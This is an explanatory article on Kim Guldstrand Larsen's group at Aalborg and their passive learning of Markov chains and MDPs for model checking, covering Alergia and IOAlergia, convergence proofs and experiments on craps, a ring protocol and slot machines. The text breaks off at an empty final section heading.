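# Kim Guldstrand Larsen's work on learning probabilistic automata for model checking

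## What is to be learned, and why

Model checking is a method for verifying hardware and software. An algorithm takes a formal model of a system and a property written in a logical language, and computes whether the model has the property or, if the model involves chance, the probability that it does. Mature tools include UPPAAL, which checks models of real-time systems, and PRISM, which checks probabilistic models. Someone must supply the model before either tool can check it.

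Engineers designing a new system can write the model as part of the design. For an existing system, they have to work backwards from its documentation, which is rarely accurate and current for legacy software, bought-in components and black boxes. In *Learning Probabilistic Automata for Model Checking*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2011) say that industry regards this work as a reason not to adopt model-based tools at all. They propose recording the system as it runs and having an algorithm build the model from the recordings. Between 2011 and 2016, Kim Guldstrand Larsen and others at Aalborg University in Denmark worked out how to do this for probabilistic models, and examined how far a result computed on such a model holds for the system itself.

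### The group and its papers

Larsen has been a professor at Aalborg since 1993 and is the prime investigator of UPPAAL, according to the speaker biography in CONFEST 2026's *Kim G. Larsen*. He shared the 2013 CAV Award for UPPAAL with Paul Pettersson and Wang Yi, according to IDEA4CPS's *Kim G. Larsen receives prestigious CAV award* (2013). Much earlier, he and Arne Skou introduced probabilistic bisimulation, a criterion for when two states of a random system behave alike. The learning work relies on this criterion. The other members of the core group were Hua Mao, Yingke Chen, Manfred Jaeger, Thomas D. Nielsen and Brian Nielsen.

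The 2011 paper deals with systems that only emit outputs. It adapts Alergia, a 1994 algorithm by Carrasco and Oncina that builds an automaton by merging states, and proves that the probabilities computed on the learned model converge to the true ones as the number of recordings grows. Sen and colleagues had already used Alergia for verification in 2004. The Aalborg group added a stronger convergence result and showed that as the model converges, so do the answers about its properties.

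Most embedded systems also react to inputs. *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2012) extends the algorithm to these systems under the name IOAlergia and tests it on simulated slot machines. The other methods need many separate runs from the same initial state, which are impractical to collect from a system such as a plant controller. *Learning Markov models for stationary system behaviors* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2012) therefore presents a version that learns from one long recording, which may begin at any moment. The resulting model can be used to check only the system's long-run behaviour, not how it starts.

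In 2014, Jaeger, Mao and colleagues published a more theoretical paper, *Continuity Properties of Distances for Markov Processes*. They looked for a sensible measure of how far an approximate model is from the true one, and found that two reasonable demands on such a measure conflict. Finally, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2016) combined the 2011 paper and the IOAlergia paper in *Learning deterministic probabilistic automata from a model checking perspective*, adding systems with random time delays, a more general convergence proof and a long experimental comparison with the main competing method. The 2016 paper is about whether the learned models are good enough for verification, and by their own account it contains no "major algorithmic novelties".

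### Chains, inputs and schedulers

The simplest model in this work is the labelled Markov chain. It has a finite set of states, a probability distribution over where a run begins, and a probability for each move from one state to another. The probabilities of the moves out of any state sum to 1. Each state carries one symbol from a finite alphabet, and an observer sees the symbols but not the states. The probability of a path is the probability of its first state times the probabilities of the moves along it.

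Parker (2011), in *Automata-based properties*, a lecture on probabilistic model checking, uses a Markov chain small enough to work by hand. From the start, the system moves to a state labelled "try". With probability 0.98 it then goes to a final state and stays there; with probability 0.01 it passes through a state labelled "fail" and returns to the start; with the remaining 0.01 it stays in "try" for another step. Staying in "try" only delays the outcome, so each attempt ends in failure with probability 0.01/0.99, or 1/99. The probability of at least three failures is therefore (1/99)³, and the probability of at most two is 1 − (1/99)³, about 0.999999. A model checker gets the same number by pairing every state with a count of the failures so far, computing the probability of ever reaching a count of three, and subtracting it from 1.

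The Aalborg algorithms produce *deterministic* chains, meaning that each chain has a single start state and no state has two possible successors with the same symbol. The transitions are still random, but the symbols read so far determine which state the chain is in. Many different strings can lead to the same state.

Determinism depends on what the observer chooses to record. One test case in the 2011 paper is the dice game craps, modelled as a chain of nine states: a start, six states for the possible values of the "point" that the player must roll again, a win and a loss. The chain is deterministic if the six values are recorded. If the recording shows only "point", the start state has six successors that look identical, so the observer cannot tell which one the game has entered. Mao and colleagues chose this coarser recording because it gives a smaller model suited to their question,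 the chance of winning within a few rolls. But the data then no longer come from the kind of source that their main theorem assumes.

For systems with inputs, the model is a Markov decision process (MDP). Each state has a separate distribution over successors for every input, but the model assigns no probabilities to the inputs, which represent possible actions by a user, an environment or a neighbouring component. In a deterministic MDP, the start state and the sequence of inputs and outputs determine the current state.

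An MDP alone assigns no probability to a run, because it doesn't specify which inputs arrive. A scheduler is a rule that picks each input, possibly at random, based on the history of states so far; a *memoryless* scheduler uses only the current state. An MDP combined with a scheduler behaves like an ordinary Markov chain, and the choice of scheduler can greatly change the probabilities. Mao and colleagues illustrate this in the 2016 paper with an MDP of three states, two inputs, α and β, and two output symbols, A and B. A scheduler that always picks β produces the string AAAA with probability 1. Another, which picks α in the start state and β everywhere else, produces it with probability 4/9. This happens if, for instance, α leads from the start to another A-state with probability 2/3 and to a B-state otherwise, while β leads from that A-state back to the start. To produce AAAA, α must then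 lead to the A-state both times it is picked, which has probability 2/3 × 1 × 2/3 = 4/9.

### What the model checker can ask

The group states its properties in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes single runs. A formula combines state labels with "and", "not" and two operators about time. "Next" refers to the following step. "A until B" requires that B occurs at some point and that A holds at every step before it. One can define "eventually" and "always" from these. Checking an LTL formula on a Markov chain means computing the total probability of the runs that satisfy it.

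The 2016 paper works through two formulas on a chain of three states. The start state is labelled A. From there, the chain moves with probability 1/3 to a second state labelled A, where it stays forever, and with probability 2/3 to a state labelled B, from which it always returns to the start.

- *A until B* holds exactly when the first move goes to the B-state. Its probability is 2/3.
- *Eventually always A* holds when the run sooner or later enters the A-state that it cannot leave. It may do so at once (1/3), after one detour through B (2/3 × 1/3), after two detours (2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3), and so on. The geometric series 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 + (2/3)² × 1/3 + … sums to 1.

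A run can alternate between the start and B for ever, but the probability of this is zero. No finite recording can settle the second formula on its own, because a B might still follow any string of A's, however long. The answer comes from the structure of the model, in which one of the A-states has no exit.

In an MDP, the probability of a formula depends on the scheduler, so the model checker reports a maximum and a minimum, which are the least upper bound and the greatest lower bound over all schedulers. In the example with α and β, the maximum for AAAA is 1 and the minimum is at most 4/9. If the formula describes an accident, a safety engineer wants the maximum, since it bounds the risk however the environment behaves.

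To model time delays, a continuous-time Markov chain also gives each state an exit rate *R*, so that the system leaves the state within *t* time units with probability 1 − e^(−*Rt*). If the start state of the three-state chain has an exit rate of 0.9, the probability of moving from there to the B-state within one time unit is 2/3 × (1 − e^(−0.9)), or about 0.40. For these models the group uses a restricted timed logic, with formulas such as "A until B, with B arriving between 1.5 and 2.3 time units from now".

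All of these are properties of single runs. The group tries to preserve only properties of this kind because each recording is one sequence of observations, with no information about what else could have happened from the same point.

### When two states are the same

A set of recordings contains many distinct histories, each of which could have led the system to a different state. The true model usually has far fewer states than there are histories, so the learner has to merge histories that ended in the same state. To do this, it needs a definition of when two histories count as ending in the same state.

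The group defines equivalence between states by their future behaviour alone. Two states of a Markov chain are equivalent if the chain assigns each set of symbol sequences the same probability when started in either one. Two states of an MDP are equivalent if every scheduler from one can be matched by a scheduler from the other that yields the same distribution, and vice versa. Merging all equivalent states of the true model gives a reduced model with identical LTL probabilities, and the algorithm aims to find this reduced model. It cannot distinguish states that differ only in their internal workings, but those differences do not matter for checking LTL properties.

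Probabilistic bisimulation is a stricter notion that goes back to Larsen and Skou's *Bisimulation Through Probabilistic Testing (Preliminary Report)* (1989). It sorts states into classes so that any two states in a class show the same symbol and have the same total probability of moving into each class. Two states are bisimilar if some such sorting puts them together. In *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (2026), Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues trace the idea to Kemeny and Snell's "lumpability" for plain Markov chains and credit Larsen and Skou with adapting it to labelled ones. They also say it is popular because merging bisimilar states shrinks a model and often shortens verification.

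Bisimilar states always produce the same distribution over sequences, but states that produce the same distribution need not be bisimilar. For example, one state might move to a single b-state, which then goes to c or d with equal probability. Another might make the random choice one step earlier, moving with equal probability to one of two b-states, one of which always leads to c and the other always to d. Both starting states produce b then c half the time and b then d half the time, but they are not bisimilar because the choice between c and d happens at different steps.

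In a deterministic chain this cannot happen, since no state may have two successors that both show b. Mao and colleagues prove in the 2011 paper that for deterministic chains the equivalence based on sequences is itself a probabilistic bisimulation. If two states give the same distribution over sequences, they show the same symbol and give each possible next symbol the same probability. The successors reached by that symbol must then also give the same distribution over later sequences, so both states move into the same classes with the same probabilities. This helps the learner because its only data are sequences, and in a deterministic chain these are enough to establish the stronger relation.

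However, both definitions require exactly equal probabilities, and a learner has only observed frequencies. Two histories that lead to the same true state will almost never have identical counts, so the learner has to use a statistical test instead of checking for equality. Fatmi and colleagues warn that merging states can be dangerous when transition probabilities are not known precisely, because a tiny error may hide a large difference in behaviour.

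### Two other ways to get an answer

The best-known method for learning an automaton is Dana Angluin's, from 1987. Her algorithm relies on a teacher who can answer whether the system accepts a given string and whether a proposed automaton is correct. No such teacher exists for a real system, so engineers approximate the second kind of answer by testing. The method also assumes noise-free answers, meaning that the system always accepts or always rejects a given input sequence. Mao and colleagues give the example of an embedded component in a mobile device, which may react differently to the same inputs in different physical surroundings. Angluin's algorithm would treat such data as contradictory, whereas a probabilistic model can represent the variation.

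Researchers have since built variants in which the teacher reports the probability of a string, and later developed query-based learners for MDPs. The Aalborg approach learns passively, without queries. It needs only existing recordings of the system's behaviour, so the system need not be available for testing. The disadvantage is that a passive learner cannot investigate behaviour that the recordings miss.

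Statistical model checking needs no model. It samples runs of the system, counts how many satisfy the property, and uses the frequency to estimate the probability or to test whether it exceeds a threshold at a chosen confidence level. This method is hard to fault for a single question about a bounded stretch of time. The group prefers to learn a model partly because the model can answer further questions without the effort of new sampling. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because stored runs can also be used to check a second property, and the group's own 2016 comparison reuses them this way.

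Other differences matter more. Engineers can combine an explicit model with models of neighbouring components, or use it to generate tests and design controllers, but they can do none of this with a list of frequencies. When a system has inputs, as Mao and colleagues note in the 2012 paper on MDPs, sampling a run is not well defined until someone fixes a scheduler, and a frequency count then describes behaviour under that scheduler, although the question was about the worst one. Finally, sampled runs are finite, which limits what statistical model checking can establish about formulas like "eventually always A".

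A learned model can go beyond the finite recordings because of the assumption that a deterministic model with finitely many states generated the data. Mao and colleagues acknowledged in 2011 that generalising from finite observations to infinite behaviour depends on this assumption being correct. Statistical model checking does not need this assumption.

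## From recorded runs to a model

### Choosing what to record

The algorithm learns from sequences of symbols, and an engineer has to decide what the symbols stand for. They might stand for a component's output messages, or for the answers to a few yes-or-no questions about its internal state. A finer set of symbols gives a more detailed model but spreads the same data over more states.

In craps, the first roll of two dice wins with 7 or 11 and loses with 2, 3 or 12. Any other total becomes the point, and the player keeps rolling until they either roll the point again and win or roll a 7 and lose. For their 2011 experiment, Mao and colleagues chose a coarser recording that reduces the nine states of the full chain to the four symbols start, point, won and lost. With 65 or more recordings, the learned model always had four states, one per symbol.

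A single "point" state is an approximation, because a 6 is easier to roll again than a 4. The error is small early in the game. The chance of winning on the next roll is 0.1157 just after the point is set and 0.1151 after one more roll that doesn't end the game. It falls close to 1/12, the value for the hardest points, only in very long games.

The other test case in the 2011 paper is a protocol for a ring of processes, each holding one bit. At every step, a process whose bit equals its predecessor's picks a new bit at random, and any other process copies its predecessor. Two neighbours with equal bits make a "token", and the ring is stable once a single token remains. With seven processes, recording every bit allows 128 symbols, and the algorithm built a model with 182 states from 10,000 recorded symbols. Recording only the number of tokens, which is always odd, gave a model with four states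 from 320 symbols. That model is enough to calculate how soon the ring becomes stable, but not to identify which process holds the last token.

### Collecting the runs

The method needs many independent runs that all begin in the same initial state. Each run must stop at a random moment that doesn't depend on what the system is doing. In the craps experiment, every recording had a 0.1 chance of ending at each step. Stopping a recording at the first sign of trouble would break this rule and leave no data about what follows a failure. If the system gets stuck, the recording should repeat the failure symbol until the random stopping point. Mao and colleagues allow one exception in the 2012 paper. Engineers can stop a run at a state if they already know that it is final and has its own unique symbol.

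Run lengths must also have no upper limit, because some states may be reachable only after many steps, and nobody knows in advance how many. The convergence proof in the 2016 paper requires the number of observations at every reachable point of the tree to grow at least in proportion to the number of runs, and a fixed cut-off would leave all points beyond it without data.

For a system with inputs, something must also choose the inputs during recording. The 2012 paper requires a *fair* scheduler, one that never stops trying any input. In the experiments, the group picked every input uniformly at random, which is simple but spends much of the data on states that are already well covered. (Later work chooses inputs more cleverly.)

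### Growing a tree and folding it up

The algorithm first arranges the recordings in a prefix tree. The root stands for the initial symbol, and every other node stands for one recorded beginning of a run, such as ABA. Each node stores how many runs continued from it with each possible next symbol. Dividing these counts by their total turns the tree into a deterministic Markov chain, but this chain only reproduces the recordings. The algorithm learns by finding nodes that represent the same state of the true model and merging them.

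Alergia and its descendants do this by sorting nodes into two groups. RED nodes are states that will appear in the final model. BLUE nodes are the immediate successors of RED nodes that are not RED themselves, and they are waiting for a decision. At the start, only the root is RED. The algorithm then repeats the following steps until no BLUE node remains:

1. Take the first BLUE node in alphabetical order of the strings.
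2. Compare it with each RED node in turn, using the compatibility test.
3. If a RED node passes, redirect the transition that led to the BLUE node so that it leads to the RED node. Then fold the BLUE node's subtree onto the RED node's, adding the counts wherever the two overlap.
4. If none passes, colour the BLUE node RED.

Finally, the algorithm turns the counts into probabilities. Runs that stopped at a node do not count towards its total, because the end of a recording is not an event in the system.

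The scheme is still in use. von Berg and Aichernig (2025), in *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning*, describe a general version built into the open-source Python library AALpy, where IOAlergia is one setting among several. They note that comparing BLUE nodes only with RED ones reduces the number of comparisons. They also explain that step 3 has to fold whole subtrees because merging two nodes in a deterministic model forces the algorithm to merge their successors under the same symbol, and then the successors of those. IOAlergia takes the first merge that passes, while other algorithms in the library score all the candidates and take the best. The 2016 convergence proof requires that the data not influence the order in which merges are tried.

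### The compatibility test

Two nodes pass the test if they have the same symbol, their observed frequencies for every next symbol are close enough, and each pair of successors under the same symbol also passes. The last condition repeats the test through both subtrees, so a difference several steps later can still make the two nodes fail.

"Close enough" comes from a bound by Wassily Hoeffding on how far an observed frequency is likely to stray from the true probability. Suppose that *n*₁ runs continued from the first node, *f*₁ of them with a given symbol, and that *n*₂ and *f*₂ are the same counts for the second node. The frequencies are compatible if

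|*f*₁/*n*₁ − *f*₂/*n*₂| < (√(1/*n*₁) + √(1/*n*₂)) × √(½ ln(2/ε)).

The bound shrinks as the counts grow. The parameter ε (epsilon) limits the risk of separating two nodes that represent the same state. A smaller ε gives a wider bound, more merging and a smaller model. If either node has no continuations, the test passes automatically.

In the 2016 paper, Mao and colleagues draw a tree for 22 runs of the three-state chain from the previous section. The chain's start state A leads either to a B-state or to an A-state with no exit. With epsilon at 0.5, the last factor in the bound is 0.83. The procedure is short enough to follow by hand.

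- *AA against the root A.* From the root, 15 of 22 runs continued with B. From AA, none of 5 did. The difference is 0.68 and the bound is 0.55, so AA becomes a new RED state.
- *AAA.* All 5 runs continued with A. The node fails against the root for the same reason, but it matches AA exactly and merges with it. The second A-state now leads back to itself.
- *AB.* No RED node shows the symbol B, so AB becomes RED.
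- *ABA against the root.* From ABA, 10 of 14 runs continued with B. The frequencies, 0.71 and 0.68, differ by 0.03, and the bound is 0.40. The successors agree as well, so the two nodes merge and their counts add up to 25 of 36.

The result has three states connected as in the true chain. The estimated probability of moving from the start to B is 25/36, or 0.69, compared with the true value of 0.67.

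With counts this small, the test can also miss a real difference. If only 4 of the 14 runs from ABA had continued with B, the difference would have been 0.396, just under the bound of 0.400, so this part of the test would still pass. A merge would then pool the counts into 19 of 36, or 0.53, which is far from both 0.68 and 0.29. With ten times as much data in the same proportions, the bound would fall to 0.126 and the test would keep the two nodes separate.

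So the test treats nodes as the same state until there is enough data to tell them apart. At this epsilon, that takes about 280 continuations from each state if their probabilities differ by 0.1, and about 28,000 if they differ by 0.01.

### Why the tests ignore earlier merges

The algorithm keeps two copies of the tree. It merges nodes in one and uses the counts in the other, which it leaves unchanged, for all tests. This looks wasteful because, after the merge above, the start state has 36 observed continuations, but the next test involving it would still use only 22. Carrasco and Oncina's 1994 version of Alergia pooled the counts instead.

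Pooling violates the assumption behind Hoeffding's bound that observations are independent. The algorithm pools two samples only if they look alike, which depends partly on chance, so the pooled samples are no longer independent. In the 2016 paper, Mao and colleagues say that this makes the pooled version very hard to analyse. They gave up the extra data to keep the algorithm consistent with their proof.

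In practice the choice seems to matter little. When the group tried both versions on the slot machine, pooling produced larger models at the same epsilon. Nodes near the tips of the tree have so few continuations that almost any two pass the test, but pooling can give them enough data to fail. When the group adjusted epsilon to make the models about the same size, pooling did not improve accuracy. AALpy users can choose either version. Von Berg and Aichernig explain that one flag makes the tests use the original tree, and that it must be switched on for IOAlergia.

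### Choosing epsilon

Epsilon can be any value above 0 and up to 2. At 2, the bound is zero, and nodes merge only if at least one of them has no data. Close to 0, all nodes with the same symbol merge. In between, the model changes slowly because the bound depends on epsilon through the square root of a logarithm. Cutting epsilon from 0.5 to 0.005 only doubles the bound.

In the 2012 paper, Mao and colleagues chose epsilon automatically. They ran IOAlergia with a series of values and scored each resulting model with the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC). The score is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the data, minus ½ × *k* × log *N*, where *N* is the number of recorded symbols and *k* is the number of states times the number of inputs times the number of outputs. It rises as the model fits the data better and falls as the model gets larger. A golden section search,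 which repeatedly narrows the interval containing the best value, usually finished after 14 to 19 runs.

This worked well on their slot machine. In the version with four spins, 640,000 symbols produced a tree of 48,373 nodes. Any epsilon between 0.002 and 0.155 gave the best-scoring model, which had 437 states, as many as the true model. The version with ten spins has 1,727 states, and the search found a model with that many states from two million symbols.

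The 2016 experiments instead set epsilon in advance, on two slot machines with 103 and 161 states. One rule kept epsilon at 0.5. Another lowered it as the data grew, as the convergence theorem requires, but the resulting models were too small at almost all data sizes. The group also tried values across the full range on one million symbols. For most of the properties they checked, epsilon between 0.5 and 1.5 gave the best results, with models that had one to ten times as many states as the true one. A model with too few states usually can't give every sequence the right probability, but one with extra states can, because several of its states can behave identically. The exception was a group of properties about how long the game can last, for which small values of epsilon worked best on the smaller machine and large values on the larger one.

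A modern user can expect the same tendency. *Learning an MDP with IOAlergia*, a tutorial for the Python library Jajapy, uses 1,000 short recordings and an epsilon of 0.5 to learn a 60-state model of a 17-state system. It notes that a smaller epsilon would have given a smaller model.

The parameter in the 2011 paper has the opposite effect. That version of the algorithm, AAlergia, takes its extra A from Dana Angluin, whose result on empirical distributions replaces Hoeffding's bound. It compares the probabilities of whole continuations rather than single next symbols. Mao and colleagues let two nodes merge if no continuation's probability differs by more than *I*(*n*₁) + *I*(*n*₂), where *I*(*n*) = √(6α ln *n*/*n*), so a larger α (alpha) means more merging and a smaller model. The convergence proof needs α above 1, which makes the test very lenient on small samples. For nodes with 22 and 14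 runs, α = 1 gives a bound of 1.98, which can never separate the nodes because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that values below 1 may do better on small data sets, and they also tune the parameter by BIC. The parameter named "alpha" in Jajapy's *Learning an MC with Alergia* behaves like epsilon, in that a smaller value gives a smaller model.

### Inputs and disabled actions

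For systems with inputs, IOAlergia keeps separate counts for each input at every node and runs Hoeffding's test for each combination of input and output. Nodes merge only if they respond alike to every input. The test passes when there are no data, so an input untried at one of the nodes cannot separate them, and the scheduler therefore has to keep trying every input.

Some inputs may be unavailable in some states, and an outside observer doesn't know which. Mao and colleagues assume in the 2012 paper that the system answers a disabled input with an error message and stays in the same state. The tree therefore records the error as a loop back to the same node, with a count of how often it occurred, and needs no new node. The test uses these counts when comparing nodes. If an input always works at one node and always fails at another, the error frequencies are 0 and 1, and with more than a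 handful of attempts the test keeps the nodes separate.

### Time delays

For systems with random time delays, each node of the tree also stores the average delay before the next symbol. In the example with 22 runs, the average at the root is 1.2 time units, so the estimated exit rate is 1/1.2, or 0.83. The true rate is 0.9.

Two nodes must now pass Hoeffding's test on their next symbols and a second test on their delays. Delays in the model are exponentially distributed, so if two nodes have the same exit rate, the ratio of their average delays approximately follows an F-distribution. Mao and colleagues accept any ratio within σ/√ε of that distribution's mean, where σ is its standard deviation. With 22 and 14 observations and ε at 0.5, the ratio may lie anywhere between 0.52 and 1.63. A node with an average delay of 1.2 would therefore be compatible with one whose average is 0.8 or 2.2.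 As with the symbols, the test can easily allow wrong merges when samples are small.

### A single run that nobody can repeat

Chen and colleagues use a different kind of model, the probabilistic suffix automaton, for a system that nobody can restart. Its states are short histories, such as "the last two symbols were *hang up* and *ring*", and the next symbol depends only on the current history. One long recording contains many occurrences of each history, and these take the place of separate runs.

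The algorithm, adapted from one by Ron, Singer and Tishby, grows its tree instead of shrinking it. It starts with no memory and considers longer and longer histories. It adds a history if looking one symbol further back improves the prediction of the next symbol by a minimum amount, with the improvement weighted by how often the history occurs. This minimum is again called epsilon, but here a smaller value gives a larger model. The value is chosen using BIC. Unlike the original algorithm, this one does not require the user to specify the length of the memory or the number of states.

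Chen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated telephone whose chance of being answered depends on how long it has been idle. The true model has 14 states and a memory of up to four symbols. From recordings of up to 2,560 symbols, the algorithm found only a five-state chain with a memory of one symbol. With 10,240 symbols, it recovered the correct structure. With 20,480, the learned model's long-run probabilities for 507 randomly generated formulas were off by 0.0005 on average, compared with 0.157 for a dummy model that gave every symbol equal probability.

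They also tried a system that no suffix automaton can represent exactly, a procedure for simulating a die with coin tosses. Its next step can depend on whether the number of heads so far is odd or even, and no fixed length of memory is enough to determine this. As the data grew from 360 symbols to 20,000, the algorithm increased the number of states from 13 to 21, and the average error fell to 0.0009. These are good approximations, but the group had no proof that the single-run method converges to the true probabilities, though it had one for the methods that use many runs.

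## Checking the learned model

For the methods that use many runs, the convergence proof first shows that the learned model has the right structure given enough data, and then that the probabilities a model checker computes on it approach the true ones.

### Getting the structure right

A model's structure consists of its states, their symbols, the start state and the moves with a probability above zero, but not the probabilities themselves. The learner's target is the structure of the reduced true model.

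The 2016 paper by Mao and colleagues assumes random stopping points and random inputs. It sets epsilon to 1/*N*^*r*, so epsilon shrinks as the number of recordings *N* grows. The strength of the result depends on *r*.

- If *r* is above 2, then with probability 1 the learned structure is wrong for only finitely many values of *N*. Beyond some point, it stays right.
- If *r* is at least 1, the probability of a wrong structure falls towards 0 as *N* grows, but the theorem does not exclude occasional relapses.
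- For systems with random time delays, the group proved only the weaker form, with epsilon somewhere between 1/*N* and 1/√*N*. It is an open problem whether the stronger form holds too.

The proof must address two kinds of error, since the test may merge nodes that represent different states or separate nodes that represent the same one. Wrong merges are easier to handle. If the true model has *m* states, any difference between two of them shows up within *m*² steps, so the tests only need to detect differences in a finite part of the tree. As the nodes there receive more and more data, the bound shrinks to zero, and every real difference eventually exceeds it.

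Wrong separations are harder to exclude because the tree keeps growing, and each new node adds tests. The proof limits the chance of a wrong separation in each test by shrinking epsilon. Mao and colleagues show that the number of nodes grows more slowly than the number of recordings. If *r* is above 2, the expected number of wrong separations summed over all values of *N* is finite, so only finitely many occur.

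Shrinking epsilon so fast is a drawback when the data set is limited, because the learner needs more data to tell two states apart. With 10,000 recordings and *r* = 3, epsilon is 10⁻¹² and the bound is 4.5 times as wide as at an epsilon of 0.5, so the learner needs about 20 times as much data. With *r* = 1, it needs about seven times as much. Mao and colleagues say that users may therefore prefer the weaker guarantee, which carries less risk of an oversimplified model.

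### From structure to probabilities

Once the structure is right, the estimated transition probabilities converge to the true ones by the law of large numbers. The second step of the proof shows that the maximum and minimum probabilities of every LTL property also converge to their true values.

Converging transition probabilities would not be enough without the right structure. Jaeger and colleagues give the example of a coin that can only land heads. The probability of "eventually tails" is 0, but if a model of the coin gives tails any chance, that probability becomes 1, because the tosses never stop. Similarly, if a system never fails but its model has a one-in-a-million chance of failure at each step, the model's probability of a failure within 1,000 steps is off by only about 0.001, but its probability of "eventually fails" is 1 instead of 0. A learner can make this mistake by merging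 a safe state with a similar one that sometimes fails. If the structure is right, every move that is impossible in the system is also impossible in the model.

To prove the second step, Mao and colleagues translate the formula into a Rabin automaton, a finite machine that reads a run and accepts or rejects it according to which of the machine's states recur forever. They pair each state of the model with each state of the automaton, much as the model checker in Parker's example paired states with a count of failures. Once a run enters certain regions of the combined model, the formula is guaranteed to hold, so its probability is the probability of reaching one of these regions. The regions depend only on which moves are possible, so they are the same for the learned and the true model. The probability of reaching them changes continuously with the transition probabilities, as long as every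 transition probability of 0 or 1 is right. For systems with inputs, the same argument works for the maximum and minimum probabilities over all schedulers.

For example, the three-state chain learned from 22 runs in the previous section has an estimated probability of 25/36, instead of 2/3, of moving from the start to B. The result for "A until B" is therefore slightly wrong, but the result for "eventually always A" is exact because it depends only on the chain's structure.

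Formulas in the group's timed logic look only a fixed time ahead, so for them continuity is enough and the proof needs no automaton.

The theorem does not establish how much data is enough, and the amount can differ from one property to another, so the group had to rely on experiments. All of its recordings came from simulations of models it already knew, so it could compare each answer with the correct one. But the experiments did not show whether real systems satisfy the assumptions.

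### The ring protocol

In the 2011 experiments on the ring of processes, Mao and colleagues asked how soon the ring becomes stable. They measured the error as half the sum, over all steps, of the absolute difference between the true and the learned probability that the ring first becomes stable at that step. This error is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Each figure below is an average over five data sets.

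| Processes | Recorded | 80 symbols | 320 | 1,280 | 5,120 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | every bit | 0.166 | 0.070 | 0.052 | 0.034 | 0.031 |
| 3 | token count | 0.206 | 0.082 | 0.011 | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| 7 | every bit | 0.698 | 0.540 | 0.405 | 0.057 | 0.033 |
| 7 | token count | 0.435 | 0.121 | 0.078 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| 11 | token count | 0.497 | 0.143 | 0.077 | 0.065 | 0.067 |
| 19 | token count | 0.704 | 0.472 | 0.208 | 0.107 | 0.106 |

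The large errors on the left arise mainly because some models learned from little data give the ring a chance of never becoming stable. With seven processes, recording only the token count gives a usable model from far less data, although the two kinds of recording end up producing about equally accurate models. At 10,000 symbols, one run of the algorithm also took only half a second on token counts, compared with 50 seconds on the full bits.

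For 11 and 19 processes, the error stopped falling between 5,120 and 10,000 symbols. This may be because the token count omits the distances between tokens, so the recordings, like the coarse recordings of craps, do not come from a deterministic model.

The group also compared the time needed for learning with the time needed to check the full model, which has about 524,000 possible configurations for 19 processes and 2.1 million for 21. Learning and loading the smaller models took 2,403 seconds for 19 processes and 2,697 seconds for 21, and answering further questions about them took almost no time. On the full models, the total time grew with each additional number of steps the group asked about. The comparison excludes the time needed to produce the recordings.

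### A slot machine with 1,727 states

The slot machine in the 2012 paper has three reels with five symbols each. The player chooses which reel to spin and may buy extra spins. In the version with ten spins, Mao and colleagues recorded five million symbols, which gave a tree of 1,135,055 nodes. The algorithm reduced it to 1,727 states, the same number as in the true model. Building the tree and running the algorithm once took about seven and a half minutes.

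Finding the right states is less impressive than it sounds, because each recorded symbol showed both the reels and the number of spins so far, which together identify the state. The algorithm only had to merge all nodes with the same symbol. The combinations that the rules allow, plus five prize states and a final state, add up to exactly 1,727.

The experiment is more informative about the probabilities and the choice of inputs. As the data grew, the learned maximum and minimum probabilities of each prize approached the true ones, and so did the highest expected winnings. A learned model can also be used to find a good strategy. The group compared the best next move in the learned and true models for the 125 positions in which each reel has been spun once. With enough data the two almost always agreed, whereas a random choice would be right a quarter of the time.

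### Comparison with statistical model checking

The 2016 slot machines have fewer states but are harder to learn, because the recording does not show how many spins the player has used. Each reel shows a bar or an apple, and bars become less likely with every round. Three bars win 10 coins and two bars win 2. The player can also press "stop", which ends the game half the time and otherwise grants two extra rounds. Both versions, one with three rounds and one with five, use only 31 output symbols.

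Mao and colleagues computed the maximum probabilities of 61 properties, such as winning the top prize at some point (0.216 on the smaller machine and 0.404 on the larger). They compared the learned models with the unmerged prefix tree. The tree contains only the recorded frequencies, so checking it is a form of statistical model checking.

The most serious error is to report that something is impossible or certain when it is neither. The table shows how many of the 61 answers had this error.

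| Symbols | Smaller machine, raw tree | Smaller machine, learned model | Larger machine, raw tree | Larger machine, learned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 12 | 4 | 14 | 8 |
| 40,000 | 9 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| 80,000 | 7 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 160,000 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 320,000 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 640,000 | 2 | 0 | – | – |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 0 | – | – |

The missing entries are for trees that were too large for PRISM to check.

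The learned model does better than the raw tree because merging smooths the data. Suppose an event requires three steps in a row, each with a probability of 0.1. Its probability is 0.001, and there is a 61% chance that it never occurs in 500 runs, in which case the raw tree gives it a probability of 0. But each of the three steps may have occurred many times after other histories. If the learner has merged those histories correctly, it can multiply the three estimated probabilities and get close to 0.001. In the experiment on the smaller machine, the raw tree did worst on six properties with true probabilities between about 0.002 and 0.04. It gave 0 for them, while the learned models came close to the true values.

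Smoothing also causes errors in the other direction. Some properties that are impossible on the smaller machine had probabilities between 0.001 and 0.01 in the learned models. On the larger machine, a player can always make the game last at least seven steps. The raw tree gave this a probability of 1, but the learned models gave it between 0.95 and 0.99, even with a lot of data. Mao and colleagues argue that such errors are usually on the safe side, since a false alarm does less harm than a false assurance. They still matter to an engineer trying to show that an accident is impossible, because a small probability in the learned model may come from either a wrong merge or a real risk.

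The group measured overall accuracy with the Kullback–Leibler distance, *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)), where *p* is the true probability and *q* the estimate. It is infinite when *q* is wrongly 0 or 1. On the smaller machine, with a million symbols, a learned model with 133 states averaged 0.0048. With natural logarithms, that is roughly the error of estimating 0.45 when the truth is 0.5. The raw tree averaged 0.012, excluding the two properties with infinite error. A learned model with only 80 states averaged 0.013, no better than the tree. Mao and colleagues conclude that neither method is clearly more accurate.

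They also point out that the test favoured statistical model checking, because every game ends and the recordings contained only completed games. Checking a property therefore never required generalising from finite recordings to endless behaviour.

### Where both methods failed

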